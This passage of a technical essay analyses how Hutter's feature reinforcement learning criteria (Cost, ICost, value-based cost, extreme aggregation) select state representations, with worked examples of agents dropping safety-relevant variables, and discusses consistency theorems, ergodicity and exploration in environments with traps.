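Splitting the state into separate features doesn't remove the extra code length either. In a dynamic Bayesian network, the person's presence would be a feature that nothing influences, with a single frequency. That nearly eliminates the penalty for frequencies, but the feature still adds 1,029 bits to the state code, 1,024 of which encode the person's comings and goings.

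ICost penalizes keeping the person far less than Cost does, as with the flickering lamp in the previous section. The rewards take 1,024 bits with or without the person, so only the parameters change the score. Hutter's general count rises from 36 to 168 parameters at five bits each, which raises ICost by 660 bits, from 1,204 to 1,864. With the smaller parameter count used for Cost, the rise would be 280 bits. The total is still below the empty map's 2,048 bits. The rise grows only with log n, reaching 1,320 bits after 1,048,576 steps, or about a thousandth of a bit per step. Even so, ICost drops the person whenever a map without the person is available.

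### Variables that change slowly

Real people do not appear and vanish at random from one step to the next. Recording someone who comes or goes once in a thousand steps takes only 0.011 bits per step, about a ninetieth of the amount in the example. A variable that changes only once takes even fewer. If a vase breaks halfway through 1,024 steps of the two-bit example, recording it adds 191 bits if the code allows for every conceivable transition, and about 23 if it covers only the transitions that occurred. In each case, about seven of those bits encode the unexpected break and the rest encode transition frequencies. The score drops the vase under both codes because recording it saves nothing, but it adds far fewer bits than the 1,208 for the flickering person.

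A variable that adds little to the code length can still be dropped, even if the reward depends on it. Suppose a delivery robot uses a door that people open and close, and the door changes state with probability 0.01 per step. The robot earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the door is open and 0.5 when it is closed.

Recording the door adds 0.081 bits per step, the entropy of a 1-in-100 event, but shortens the code for the rewards. The door is open half the time, so rewards come up 62.5% of the time overall, and a map that ignores the door needs 0.954 bits per step to code them. A map that records the door needs 0.811 bits when the door is open and 1 bit when it is closed, or 0.906 on average. The saving of 0.049 bits per step is smaller than the 0.081 bits added, so minimizing Cost selects the map that ignores the door.

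The door would have to change less often than about once in 184 steps for Cost to keep it. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the robot could gain by knowing about the door. Suppose there is a second route that works 60% of the time whatever the door does. A robot that knows the door's state can take the better route each time and succeed on 67.5% of steps, while one that doesn't can succeed on at most 62.5%. But if the robot tried both routes equally often while gathering its data, the door affected only half of the rewards. The saving falls to 0.024 bits, while the number of bits needed to record the door stays the same. Adding the second route therefore makes the door's state useful to the robot but weakens the case for recording it.

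ICost gives the opposite result here. Because the door rarely changes, rewards come in good and bad stretches, and a model with two hidden conditions can predict them better than a model with one. With a single route, the gain is about 0.02 bits per step under a linear approximation, which outweighs the additional parameters within a few thousand steps.

### A signal that the agent needs now

ICost does not prevent the loss of a variable that matters for only one step. For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and a light. At each step, a fair coin flip determines whether the light points left or right. Pressing the button on that side gives a reward of 1, and pressing the other gives 0. An agent that can tell where the light points can get 1 per step, while an agent whose state doesn't include the light gets ½ on average, whatever it does.

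Suppose the agent has pressed buttons at random for 1,024 steps. The one-state map needs no bits for states. For each button, it has one list of 512 rewards, half of them 1 and half 0. The entries take 1,024 bits and the frequencies take 2 × ½ × 9 = 9 bits, so the map's score is 1,033.

A map that records the light has two states and four state-action pairs, and each pair is visited 256 times. The light's next direction is a coin flip, so the state entries take 1,024 bits and their frequencies take 4 × ½ × 8 = 16 bits. The rewards follow from the light and the button, so their entries take no bits. There are eight reward lists, one for each combination of light, button and next light, and their frequencies take 8 × ½ × 7 = 28 bits. The total is 1,068 bits, and the map that minimizes Cost omits the light.

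Including the light in the state shortens the reward code by exactly one bit per step and lengthens the state code by the same amount. The choice therefore depends on the bits needed to code the frequencies. Including the light takes more of these bits, and the difference grows with log n, from 35 bits here to 85 after 1,048,576 steps. However long the agent presses buttons at random, it won't collect evidence that would return the light to the state.

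Better behaviour makes the loss of distinctions worse. If somebody had pressed the correct button at every step, all the rewards would be 1. Since the actions need no code, the one-state map could then encode the whole history in nine bits.

| Map | Score after random presses | Score after correct presses |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 1,033 | 9 |
| Light recorded | 1,068 | 1,049 |

So when the agent has always used the light perfectly, the score favours the one-state map, which forgets the light, by 1,040 bits. Under that map, both buttons would have always given a reward of 1, and the agent would have no reason to choose one over the other. Demonstrations by a careful expert could similarly lack evidence that the expert's care was necessary.

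ICost also drops the light. The light makes the next reward certain for anyone who looks at it, but the ICost code for the rewards doesn't use the light's observed direction. Instead, it sums the probability of the reward sequence over all the ways the light might have pointed. Since the light is a fresh coin flip each time, the two-state model gives each reward after a random press a probability of ½, exactly as the one-state model does. Both maps therefore need 1,024 bits for the rewards, and by Hutter's count the light adds four parameters, or 20 bits.

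Hutter and Sunehag point to this limitation when they discuss side information, such as the agent's observations. They observe that the selected map may not use side information that leaves the entropy rate (the sequence's long-run unpredictability, in bits per step) unchanged. Their example is information that helps for only a finite number of steps ahead. Ignoring it is harmless for someone forecasting average rewards over years, but an agent choosing a button needs precisely the information that helps for one step.

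Both scores would keep the light if it were more predictable. If it stayed the same nine times in ten, encoding it would take only 0.47 bits and still save one bit. The light would be no more useful to the agent than before, because a one-state agent would still lose half a point per step by ignoring it.

The imbalance gets worse with more alternatives. In a parcel-sorting version of the task, the light becomes one of 16 equally common labels, the buttons become 16 chutes, and the reward is 1 only when the agent picks the chute that matches the label. Recording the label takes four bits per step. When the agent chooses at random, it is right once in 16 steps, so the reward's entropy is 0.34 bits per step, and recording the label can't save more than that. Cost is therefore lower without the label by nearly 3.7 bits per step, so the label is dropped and the agent gets only one parcel in 16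 right. A reward with two possible values can never contribute more than one bit per step to the saving, however much the agent would gain from knowing the variable.

The weighted score of Nguyen and colleagues, which counts reward bits more heavily than state bits, can reverse the result in these cases. Any weight below one half on the state code is enough to do so for the light in a long history, while the parcel labels need a weight below about 0.08. No weighting changes the result for the person in the two-bit example, because keeping that distinction saves no reward bits.

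### The size of a reward

Hutter's basic code treats rewards as symbols. It counts how often each value occurs in a list, and the number of bits depends only on those counts. Hutter restricts the code to a small set of rewards, such as −1, 0 and +1. Replacing −1 with −1,000,000 everywhere would not change any map's score. The size of a reward matters later, when the agent computes the values of its actions, but by then the map already determines what those values can depend on.

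If an accident happens once in a million steps and takes away a million points, it lowers the average reward by one point per step but adds only about 0.00002 bits per step to the code. An unpredicted accident adds about 21.4 bits in total, made up of 19.9 bits (log₂ 1,000,000) for the accident itself and 1.4 bits because the possibility of an accident makes every ordinary step slightly less certain.

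Cost may leave out a variable that predicts accidents until several have happened, even if the variable predicts every accident perfectly and its values take no bits to code. One such variable could be a memory of what the state recorded one step earlier. For instance, an accident may follow whenever a valve has been shut for two steps in a row. The state already shows whether the valve is shut now, so at the next step that reading is already known and takes no bits to code. Suppose that an accident happens once every million steps and that adding this memory requires 12 more frequencies, at ½ log n bits each. After six accidents, the memory has saved 128 bits, but the frequencies take 135. After seven, it has saved 150 bits and the frequencies take 136. The agent must therefore go through about seven accidents before its state includes the memory.

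Most warnings are weaker. A variable that is on half the time, with all the accidents falling in that half, only doubles the estimated chance of an accident when it is on. Including it shortens the code by one bit per accident, so the score favors including it only after about 164 accidents. Both numbers are the same whether an accident scratches a wall or destroys the building. The search must also propose the variable, and the agent must still be running by then.

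A warning lamp can do worse than either. Suppose the lamp comes on without notice once in a million steps, and an accident follows at the next step unless the agent brakes. The lamp predicts accidents perfectly, but it is as rare and hard to predict as the accidents themselves. Recording it takes 21.4 bits per occasion and saves at most 21.4, so the extra bits needed to encode the frequencies make keeping it a net loss. If the agent braked half the time during its random exploration, the savings are also halved, since no accident follows when it brakes. Cost therefore drops the lamp however many accidents occur, and ICost drops it for the same reason that it drops the signal light. The result could change for a lamp that stayed on through a long period with many accidents, because recording one surprising event would then save bits on several others.

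These results depend on coding rewards as symbols. For dynamic Bayesian networks, Hutter allows any real number as a reward and uses a code based on squared error, whose main term is

(n/2) × log(sum of squared errors)

Here the size of the loss matters a great deal. Suppose a million rewards deviate from their predictions with a variance of 1, except for a single accident that lowers the reward by a million points. The accident raises the sum of squared errors from about a million to about a trillion. A feature that accounts for it therefore saves about ten million bits, many times more than including the lamp would add. If the accident lowered the reward by one point, the same feature would save 0.7 bits. With this code, one recorded disaster can be enough to bring a distinction into the state, provided that the reward reflects how bad the disaster was.

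### Variables that never disagreed

Whether a variable is kept depends on the penalty for including it and also on whether other variables carry the same information. Suppose a cleaning robot loses a point whenever it vacuums while somebody is asleep in the room. In the robot's history, the curtains were closed whenever somebody slept there and open at all other times.

The curtains and the sleeper divide the recorded history into exactly the same blocks. Once the state records one of them, adding the other changes neither the code length for states nor the code length for rewards. Maps based on the curtains, the sleeper or both produce identical sequences apart from the names of the states, so ICost can't distinguish them either.

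The only remaining term is CL(Φ), which breaks such ties in favour of the simplest map. This rules out a map that uses both variables, because its description is longer than that of a map that uses one. The choice between the curtains and the sleeper then depends on which is easier to compute from the camera image. Detecting brightness at the window is probably much easier than recognising a person under a blanket. If the designer leaves out CL(Φ), the maps stay tied and the search selects whichever it reaches first.

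The robot then behaves perfectly until somebody naps with the curtains open. From that point the maps make different predictions, and because the robot keeps its raw history, it can still switch to the better map once it has enough evidence. Suppose the map that records sleeping people takes 35 more bits to describe, and the lost points are exceptions in a list of 1,024 otherwise identical rewards. Three exceptions lengthen the code for that list by about 30 bits, and four by about 38. Ignoring any difference in how predictable the curtains and the sleeper are, the robot has to wake somebody four times before the map that records sleeping people gets the lower score.

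## What the consistency theorems guarantee

The histories in the earlier examples had a fixed length. An agent's history keeps growing, so it also matters which maps the score selects in the long run. Hutter and Sunehag proved a set of consistency theorems about this in 2010. Each theorem gives conditions under which, from some step N onwards, the score selects only maps that are optimal in a stated sense.

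### The three theorems

Most of their paper is about prediction, with no agent involved. A sequence y₁, y₂, … of symbols from a finite set arrives one symbol at a time, and the aim is to forecast how it will behave in the long run. The candidate maps are finite-state machines, which compute each new state from the previous state and the newest symbol:

sₙ = ψ(sₙ₋₁, yₙ)

A machine has bounded memory if, for some fixed number κ, the last κ + 1 symbols always determine its state. For coin flips, a machine that stores the last two flips has bounded memory, with κ = 1. A machine that tracks whether the number of heads so far is odd or even does not, since a flip from long ago still affects its state.

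Every map gives rise to a statistical model of the sequence. Counting how often each state follows each other state, and how often each symbol accompanies each state, gives the parameters of a hidden Markov model (HMM). This is a Markov chain of states, each of which emits symbols with fixed probabilities. The map's score is then

−log P(y₁…yₙ) + pen(n, S)

The first part of the score is the number of bits needed to encode the sequence under the map's HMM. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of states S and with n, but more slowly than n, so that pen(n, S)/n goes to zero. A penalty of half of log n bits per parameter meets this requirement. When the states depend only on the sequence, Cost and ICost both reduce to this score.

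Theorem 26, the main result, covers a finite list of bounded-memory machines and a sequence generated by a bounded-memory machine. This source must be ergodic, meaning that its states form a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other. Then, with probability 1, there is a step N after which every selected map has an HMM whose parameters converge to the optimal ones. If some map on the list can represent the source exactly, the optimal parameters are the true ones.

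Theorem 29 extends this to side information, a second sequence that the machine reads but need not predict. For example, a machine that forecasts electricity demand might also read weather reports. The score is now ICost, and "optimal" refers only to the sequence to be predicted.

Theorem 34 adds an agent. The rewards are now the sequence to predict, and the observations and actions are side information. The theorem assumes that a bounded-memory machine generates the environment, with the machine's state and the agent's action determining the probabilities of the next observation and reward. It also assumes that the agent's action frequencies in each state of this machine converge, and that the environment is ergodic under every way of acting that meets this condition. Under these assumptions, ICost eventually selects only maps whose HMMs converge to the optimal model of the rewards.

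### Why an inferior model eventually loses

The proof compares two rates of growth. As n increases, the code length per symbol under a given map converges to the cross-entropy between the true source and the map's model. This is the average number of bits per symbol needed to encode the source's output with a code fitted to the model. It is lowest when the model assigns the same probabilities as the true source.

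If one map's cross-entropy is C bits per step higher than another's, its code is about C × n bits longer after n steps. The penalty may favour the inferior map, but only by an amount that grows more slowly than n, so the inferior map eventually scores worse. On a finite list, each inferior map has a last step at which it can be selected, and N is later than all of these steps.

N can be very large, and the theorems put no upper limit on it. Consider a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.6. Remembering the previous symbol saves 0.029 bits per step but requires one more parameter. On average, the total saving exceeds the bits needed to encode that parameter after about 120 steps. This takes about 25,000 steps if the probability is 0.51, and about 3.8 million if it is 0.501. Someone who inspects the agent's current map cannot tell from the theorems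 whether N has passed.

### Infinitely many candidate maps

A designer may not want to fix a finite list of maps in advance. With infinitely many maps, a larger one always fits the noise in the data slightly better, so the penalty has to be large enough to stop the selected map from growing indefinitely.

Proposition 27 gives two sufficient conditions. First, for every k, the number of candidate maps with at most k states must be finite, as it is for suffix trees and bounded-memory machines. Second, if the smallest optimal model has m states, then from some step on its score must beat that of every HMM with more than m states. The selected map then eventually has at most m states, which leaves only finitely many candidates.

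Whether the second condition holds depends on the penalty. For HMMs in general, Hutter and Sunehag cite a proof that it holds when the penalty is log n times a cubic polynomial in the number of states. Without side information, they conjectured (Conjecture 28) that the lighter penalty of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), half of log n per free parameter, is enough.

The conjecture builds on a theorem about the simpler choice of how many recent symbols to remember. Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, proved that BIC eventually finds the correct number, even without a preset upper limit. They also proved that the minimum description length estimator, which BIC approximates, fails when the symbols are independent and equally likely. The correct number is then zero, so the estimator can only err by choosing too high a number. The codes behind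 the two estimators differ only by a constant for each list of outcomes, but those constants can add up when the number of lists is unlimited.

Researchers have since proved results close to the conjecture for suffix trees. *Context Tree Estimation for Not Necessarily Finite Memory Processes* (Csiszár and Talata, 2005) proved that BIC finds the right tree if the depth of the candidate trees grows more slowly than log n. *Consistency of the Unlimited BIC Context Tree Estimator* (Garivier, 2006) showed that this limit is unnecessary for sources with finite memory.

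*Minimal Markov Models* (2010) goes beyond trees by grouping all strings of a fixed length that give the next symbol the same probabilities, and shows that BIC consistently finds this grouping. *Context Tree Estimation in Variable Length Hidden Markov Models* (2011) proves consistency for trees with hidden states, which are closer to the case with side information, using a penalty slightly heavier than BIC's.

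None of these results covers all bounded-memory machines and all competing HMMs, so Conjecture 28 does not follow from them. But they do show that, for suffix trees without side information, the score eventually selects the smallest correct tree, which is what Hutter and Sunehag wanted from the conjecture.

*Context Tree Selection* (Garivier and Leonardi, 2010) derives finite-sample bounds on the chance that the selected tree contains an unneeded split and on the chance that it lacks a needed one. The first bound requires no assumption about how the influence of the past fades. With two symbols, 1,024 observations and a penalty 32 times as heavy as BIC's, this bound is about 0.2%. The second bound requires that the influence of the past fade with distance and that at least one symbol always remain possible. The guarantee against keeping unneeded memory therefore applies more widely than the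 guarantee against losing needed memory.

### Optimal for predicting rewards

For an agent, "needed" means needed to predict the rewards. In the two-bit example, where each reward reveals the last two coin flips, the smallest optimal HMM has four states. A map that also records whether a person is in the room has eight. Both model the rewards equally well, so Theorem 34 permits either, and only the penalty distinguishes them. Under the conditions of Proposition 27, the selected map eventually has at most four states. Recording the coin flips takes all four, so from then on the agent never records whether a person is in the room.

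The same reasoning applies to any distinction that adds states without improving reward prediction, provided that some optimal map leaves it out. The consistency theorems guarantee that selection removes such distinctions, and collecting more data makes their removal more certain.

The agent with two buttons and a light satisfies Theorem 34 even though it loses a distinction that affects its reward. The machine behind its environment has two states, one for each direction of the light, and the current observation shows which state it is in. The light can switch from either direction to the other. The agent presses at random, so its action frequencies converge to one half. Its rewards are then a sequence of fair coin flips, and the optimal HMM for such a sequence has a single state that emits 0 and 1 equally often. The one-state map produces exactly this model, so it is optimal by the theorem's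 standard, although the agent gets half a point per step on average when it could get a whole one.

Hutter and Sunehag's warning about the entropy rate, a long-run average, applies here. Someone who sees the light and knows which button comes next can predict one reward with certainty, so encoding the next m rewards takes m − 1 bits instead of m. Over 1,000 steps, this lowers the average from 1 bit per reward to 0.999, and the difference vanishes in the limit.

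Because actions count as side information, the optimal model describes the rewards received under the agent's own past behaviour. To choose actions well, the agent also needs to know what rewards other actions would have brought. If it never tries an action, that action's frequency converges to zero and the theorem still applies. Hutter and Sunehag discuss the acting agent only briefly and leave the question of how it should choose its actions to "ongoing work".

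### Maps that also encode the observations

Cost can preserve a distinction that is irrelevant to the reward if the candidate maps are injective. Injective here means that the sequence of states determines the observations and rewards. Suffix trees with at least one split have this property.

For an injective map, the probability of the state sequence equals the joint probability of the observations and rewards. Cost encodes the states, so it is in effect a joint code for observations and rewards, and Theorem 26 applies to their joint sequence. The selected maps must therefore also be optimal for predicting the observations, and they keep memory that makes the observations more predictable. Hutter and Sunehag call this result "more conclusive" than the one for ICost.

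Suppose a delivery robot watches a street where a parked van blocks part of the view. Whenever nobody is to the left of the van or behind it, a new pedestrian appears on the left at the next step with probability 0.1. The pedestrian spends one step hidden behind the van and then comes out on the right. The robot's reward does not depend on pedestrians.

A map that keeps only the latest observation assigns the same state to an empty street and a street with a pedestrian hidden behind the van. Under this map, the observations take 0.78 bits per step to encode. If the map also keeps the previous observation when the street looks empty, they take 0.39. Over 1,024 steps this saves about 400 bits, far more than the extra frequencies take to encode. Minimizing Cost therefore selects the map with memory, which preserves the distinction between the two streets, while minimizing ICost would select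 the map without it.

Under Cost, this protection covers anything that makes the observations more predictable, so it applies equally to the movements of clouds and pedestrians. The protection also disappears if the candidates include a non-injective map, such as the one-state map, which scored better in the previous section than every tree that recorded the person in the room.

### Guarantees about the reward itself

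Other researchers have bounded the acting agent's regret, the difference between the reward it collects and what the best policy would have collected. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presents an algorithm for an agent with several candidate maps, at least one of which produces an MDP. The algorithm's regret after T steps is of order T^(2/3).

An agent that always ignored the light would lose half a point per step, or 500,000 points in a million steps. A bound of order T^(2/3) allows a loss of 10,000 points times a constant over the same number of steps, so an agent that satisfies the bound cannot ignore the light throughout a long enough run.

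*Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) improves the regret rate, and *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) extends the approach to candidate representations that only approximate an MDP. According to the 2014 paper, identifying the true model is "subordinate" to minimising regret, since the goal is to learn to behave optimally quickly.

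These bounds resolve a question about acting that Hutter and Sunehag left open, but they measure only reward, so they don't guarantee the safety of the person in the room. The two papers from 2013 also assume a weakly communicating MDP, in which the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state, so no mistake can permanently lower it.

### Events that happen only once

The consistency theorems rest on a related assumption, ergodicity. An ergodic chain can return to every state it leaves, so the theorems exclude a machine that goes from "vase intact" to "vase broken" and never back. For an acting agent, the assumption must hold under every way of acting whose frequencies converge, so nothing the agent could keep doing may permanently close off part of the environment. Yet Hutter himself had described reality in 2009 as non-ergodic and impossible to reset.

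Relaxing the assumption would not protect the vase. Theorem 15, a more general result from which Theorem 26 follows, requires only that the relevant frequencies and average code lengths converge. They can converge even if the vase breaks at step 500, because it stays broken afterwards. The break occurs once, so its long-run frequency is zero, and the bits it adds to the code, divided by n, go to zero as n grows. The optimal model then describes the world after the break, so it need not distinguish an intact vase from a broken one.

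The bounded-memory requirement excludes other distinctions, including some that are fully reversible. Suppose a kitchen robot should remember that it smelled gas until somebody airs the room. Gas and fresh air can alternate forever, so the environment can be ergodic. But the robot may have smelled the gas any number of steps ago, so no fixed κ is always enough. If the robot takes one step per second, a smell from eight in the morning is 14,400 steps old by noon. A two-state machine could store the warning by switching to one state when the robot smells gas and to the other when somebody opens the window. The last κ steps do not always determine that machine's state, so it does not have bounded memory and the theorems do not cover it.

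It is also impossible to check from experience whether a source has finite memory. *Nonparametric statistical inference for the context tree of a stationary ergodic process* (2014) shows that no test for a finite context tree eventually settles on the correct answer for every process.

Recoverability is a weaker assumption than ergodicity, but it still doesn't account for everything people care about. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, calls an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. Dai prefers this to asking whether the agent can return to an earlier state, because some irreversible changes are harmless or even welcome, such as mixing cream into coffee. But an environment can also be recoverable when a robot in it breaks a vase, as long as the breakage doesn't affect the robot's future rewards.

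### Exploration over merged states

Even where every mistake is reversible, the agent has to collect the data from which it selects its map, and its current map affects what it explores. An imaginary extra state with a very high reward gives Hutter's agent an incentive to try unfamiliar actions. The agent records one fictitious transition to this state from each state-action pair. After nine real visits, the pair has ten transitions on record, so the agent estimates a 1-in-10 chance of reaching the imaginary state. After 999 visits, the estimate is 1 in 1,000.

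These counts refer to abstract states. Suppose a cleaning robot has driven fast across dry floors 999 times and its map gives wet floors the same state. On its first wet floor, the robot treats driving fast as something it has already done 999 times and predicts the outcome entirely from dry floors. If wet floors had their own state, the count would start from zero and the estimated chance of reaching the imaginary state would be 1,000 times as high.

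Nguyen and colleagues use a different method with the same weakness. Their agent begins with optimistic action values, at least as high as the largest total discounted reward it could receive. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, that is 10. Experience then lowers these values. But the agent stores only one value for each abstract state and action, so if an abstract state covers both dry and wet floors, driving on dry floors also lowers the value for driving on wet ones.

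As a result, the robot has no particular reason to investigate wet floors and gathers evidence about them only when its routine takes it there. This slows the search for a map that separates the two cases. But a separate state would not be a safeguard by itself, because the large bonus would give the robot a reason to drive fast on the wet floor just to find out what happens.

### Agents in environments with traps

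In some environments, exploring can destroy the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that this requirement is weak: an agent that destroys itself at the first step meets it, because its later actions make no difference.

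Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", a term they chose because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself can do very little else.

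The proof relies on possibilities that the agent can never rule out. If it gives up on a course of action after 50 attempts, everything it has seen is still consistent with an environment in which the 51st would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment cannot ignore that possibility, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it falls towards zero as the attempts continue. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap because one of them might contain hidden treasure.

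The theorem does not directly apply to an agent with a finite list of feature maps, because such an agent does not have to succeed in every computable environment. But Hutter's exploration bonus has a similar effect. The bonus increases as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and Hutter suggests letting γ approach 1 as the history grows. As a result, the agent still has a reason to try actions it has rarely taken, including dangerous ones.

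Cohen and colleagues argue that the common assumption of ergodicity may have entirely misled researchers working on safe exploration. An algorithm designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real one, because the assumption rules out such failures. Other simplifying assumptions often do little harm. For example, an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise may do only slightly worse on real noise. The objection to ergodicity also applies to the consistency theorems, whose conclusions hold only where nothing can go permanently wrong.

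One way out is to stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses between an action that always gives half a point and another that may start giving a full point at some unknown time. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will ever give a point is below 1%, and further tests are not worth the lost reward. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop, even though it means the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

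One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it collects at least as much reward as the mentor would and hands over control less and less often. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety during exploration depends on the mentor's, so the people who deploy it must trust the mentor to avoid the outcomes they fear.

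Mentee uses its full history to judge how much it has left to learn, so it cannot mistake a new hazard for a familiar situation because the two share an abstract state. This requires an idealised calculation over all computable environments. A practical agent would probably have to work with abstract states. If it selected them by Cost from a mentor's record, it could lose the distinctions the mentor relied on to act well, just as the light seemed irrelevant in the button example because the presses were correct.

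## Selecting states by value instead of prediction

Cost and ICost both select maps that omit the light showing which button gives reward. This is a reason to doubt a criterion whose suitability Hutter himself had left open. Two later proposals judge a map by how well its states capture the value of actions.

### The value-based cost

Daswani and colleagues made the first proposal in 2013. Their agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each state and action. It fills the table by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that compares each entry with what happens next and corrects it. The error at step t is

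Δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ × max Q(sₜ₊₁,a) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)

The first two terms are the reward that arrived plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The last term is what the table predicted. The value-based cost of a map adds up the squared errors, using the table that makes them smallest:

Cost(Φ) = min over Q of ½ Σ Δₜ² + Reg(Φ)

Reg(Φ) is a regulariser that penalises large maps. Daswani and colleagues use an ℓ0 regulariser, which counts parameters regardless of their magnitude.

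The value-based cost is meant to avoid wasting capacity on features irrelevant to value. In their 2014 review, Hutter and two colleagues compare the difference between the prediction-based and value-based scores to the difference between generative and discriminative learning. A generative spam filter learns what spam and ordinary mail look like, while a discriminative one learns only how to tell them apart. Daswani adds in *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs* that the value-based cost allows smaller representations.

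Unlike Cost, the value-based cost has no term for the next state's code length. Adding a variable to a map cannot raise the smallest possible error, because the larger table can copy every entry of the smaller one. A variable that flips at random therefore adds only to the regulariser, whereas it adds a full bit to Cost at every step.

In the light example, suppose there are 1,024 random presses and γ = 0. With one state, the best value for each button is ½, so every prediction is wrong by ½ and the error term is ½ × 1,024 × ¼ = 128. With the light in the state, the table predicts every reward and the error term is 0. The regulariser penalises including the light because the table grows from two entries to four. If the penalty is ½ log n per entry, as in Hutter's codes, the two extra entries add 10. This is less than the 128 removed from the error term, so the light is kept in the state.

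The parcel sorter also benefits, but only after more steps. With 16 labels and 16 chutes, recording the label adds 240 entries. With random choices, the error is about 0.03 per step without the label and zero with it. With the same penalty per entry, the total reduction in error exceeds the added penalty after 65,536 steps, whereas under Cost it never does.

### Large losses and missing mistakes

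Because the errors are in units of reward, the size of a reward matters. Hutter's basic code always drops a warning lamp that comes on once in a million steps, just before an accident. Under the value-based cost with γ = 0, a single unforeseen accident that takes away a million points adds about 500 billion to the error, and recording the lamp removes nearly all of it. If the accident takes away only one point, recording the lamp reduces the error by just half a unit per accident, and the agent would need about 52 accidents to justify two more table entries.

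The value-based cost does not solve the problem of perfect demonstrations. If every press was correct, a one-state table makes no errors, and the regulariser removes the light. Hutter and colleagues had the same problem when learning Atari games from an expert planning program. Perfect demonstrations give no information about potential mistakes, so they forced the program to choose worse actions with some probability. In the button task, an expert who errs one time in ten raises the one-state error from 0 to 46, which is enough to keep the light. Deliberate errors are harmless in a video game, but a robot that works among people would need a simulator or some other safe source of mistakes.

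### Distinctions that the reward ignores

If a variable has no bearing on reward, recording it cannot improve the table in the long run, so the regulariser alone determines the outcome and the variable is dropped. The value-based cost therefore provides no more reason than ICost to keep a variable that records whether a person is in the room.

Selecting by value may still keep the person by accident. In the two-bit example, Hutter's trees cannot record the coin without the person, and Cost selected the empty tree. With γ = 0, the value-based error is 640 for the empty tree and 128 for the tree that keeps the latest observation, so selecting by value gives the second tree, which records both the coin and the person. A richer class of maps that could record the coin alone would remove this protection.

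Looking further ahead complicates the result. With γ = 0.9, a state whose latest flip is 1 is worth 2 points more than a state whose latest flip is 0. The next flip is random, so the value of the next state varies unpredictably by 2 points, and the formula counts this variation as error. With the correct values in the table, the error term is 1,004, which is worse than the 640 for a map that ignores the flips. A different table lowers the error term to 554, but in that table the values for the two flips differ by 0.61 points instead of 2.

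Q-learning is meant to learn the correct values, so an agent that filled its table this way and then applied the formula would drop the coin, and the person with it. The value-based cost therefore still penalizes unpredictable features, but only those that make the next state's value unpredictable. The light is not penalized because an agent that can see it does equally well in either case.

### Extreme aggregation

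Hutter approached the matter from the other direction in 2014. He supposed that the optimal action values Q* were known for every history and worked out how few states an agent could manage with. His map rounds these values down to a grid of width ε:

Φ(h) = (⌊Q*(h,a)/ε⌋ for each action a)

With two actions, the grid is like a sheet of graph paper. The value of one action gives a history's horizontal position, and the value of the other gives its vertical position. This method, called extreme aggregation, assigns all histories in the same square to one state.

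The merged states need not form an MDP. Hutter gives an example in which two situations share a merged state. With γ = 0.9, the first gives a reward of 0.24 and then leads to either of two merged states with equal probability. The second gives no reward and always leads to the better of the two. Both situations have a value of 4.74, so merging them loses nothing even though they lead to different futures.

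The agent can still treat the squares as an MDP. It averages the transitions and rewards of all the histories in a square and solves the resulting model, called the surrogate MDP. Hutter proves that the policy found this way falls short of the best possible value by at most 2ε/(1−γ)², whatever the environment and however the agent weights the histories in the average. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.005, the proof runs as follows:

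1. Let δ be the largest gap between a value in the surrogate MDP and the true value for any history in that state. Averaging over a square contributes at most ε to the gap. Errors about the next state contribute at most γδ. So δ ≤ ε + γδ, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1−γ) = 0.05.
2. The surrogate MDP may overrate a bad action by δ and underrate the best one by δ. The action that it recommends is therefore at most 2δ = 0.1 worse than the best, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards.
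3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. The discounted total is at most 0.1/(1−γ) = 1.

This also limits the number of states. Hutter assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here. If ε′ is the loss that the designer accepts, his Theorem 11 states that the number of states is at most

(3/(ε′(1−γ)³))^|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. For γ = 0.9, two actions and ε′ = 1, a tenth of the maximum value, this comes to 3,000² = 9 million. The grid itself has 2,001² squares, or about 4 million. With ten actions the bound rises to 5.9 × 10³⁴.

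The bound holds for every environment, however large. As Majeed points out, adding more observations does not increase the number of states. A robot can get a better camera and a microphone without needing any new states, because the states have to represent only the values of its actions.

### Finding such a map without knowing Q*

Hutter acknowledges that an agent knowing Q* could pick the best action without the map. He answers that if the candidate maps include one that represents Q* well, and the selection favours such maps, nobody needs to check whether the states form an MDP.

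A map's own values cannot show that the map is too coarse, because the values of any surrogate MDP satisfy that MDP's Bellman equation. In the button task with γ = 0.9, the one-state map gives both buttons a value of 5. The error shows up only in comparison with a finer map that records the light, where the correct button is worth 10 and the other 9.

Hutter therefore sketches a search that compares maps in pairs. It selects the coarser map if the finer one assigns the same action values and best actions to all the states that the coarser one merges. With unlimited data and at least one exact map among the candidates, an exhaustive search ends with an exact map that has as few states as possible, which removes every distinction not needed to represent the values.

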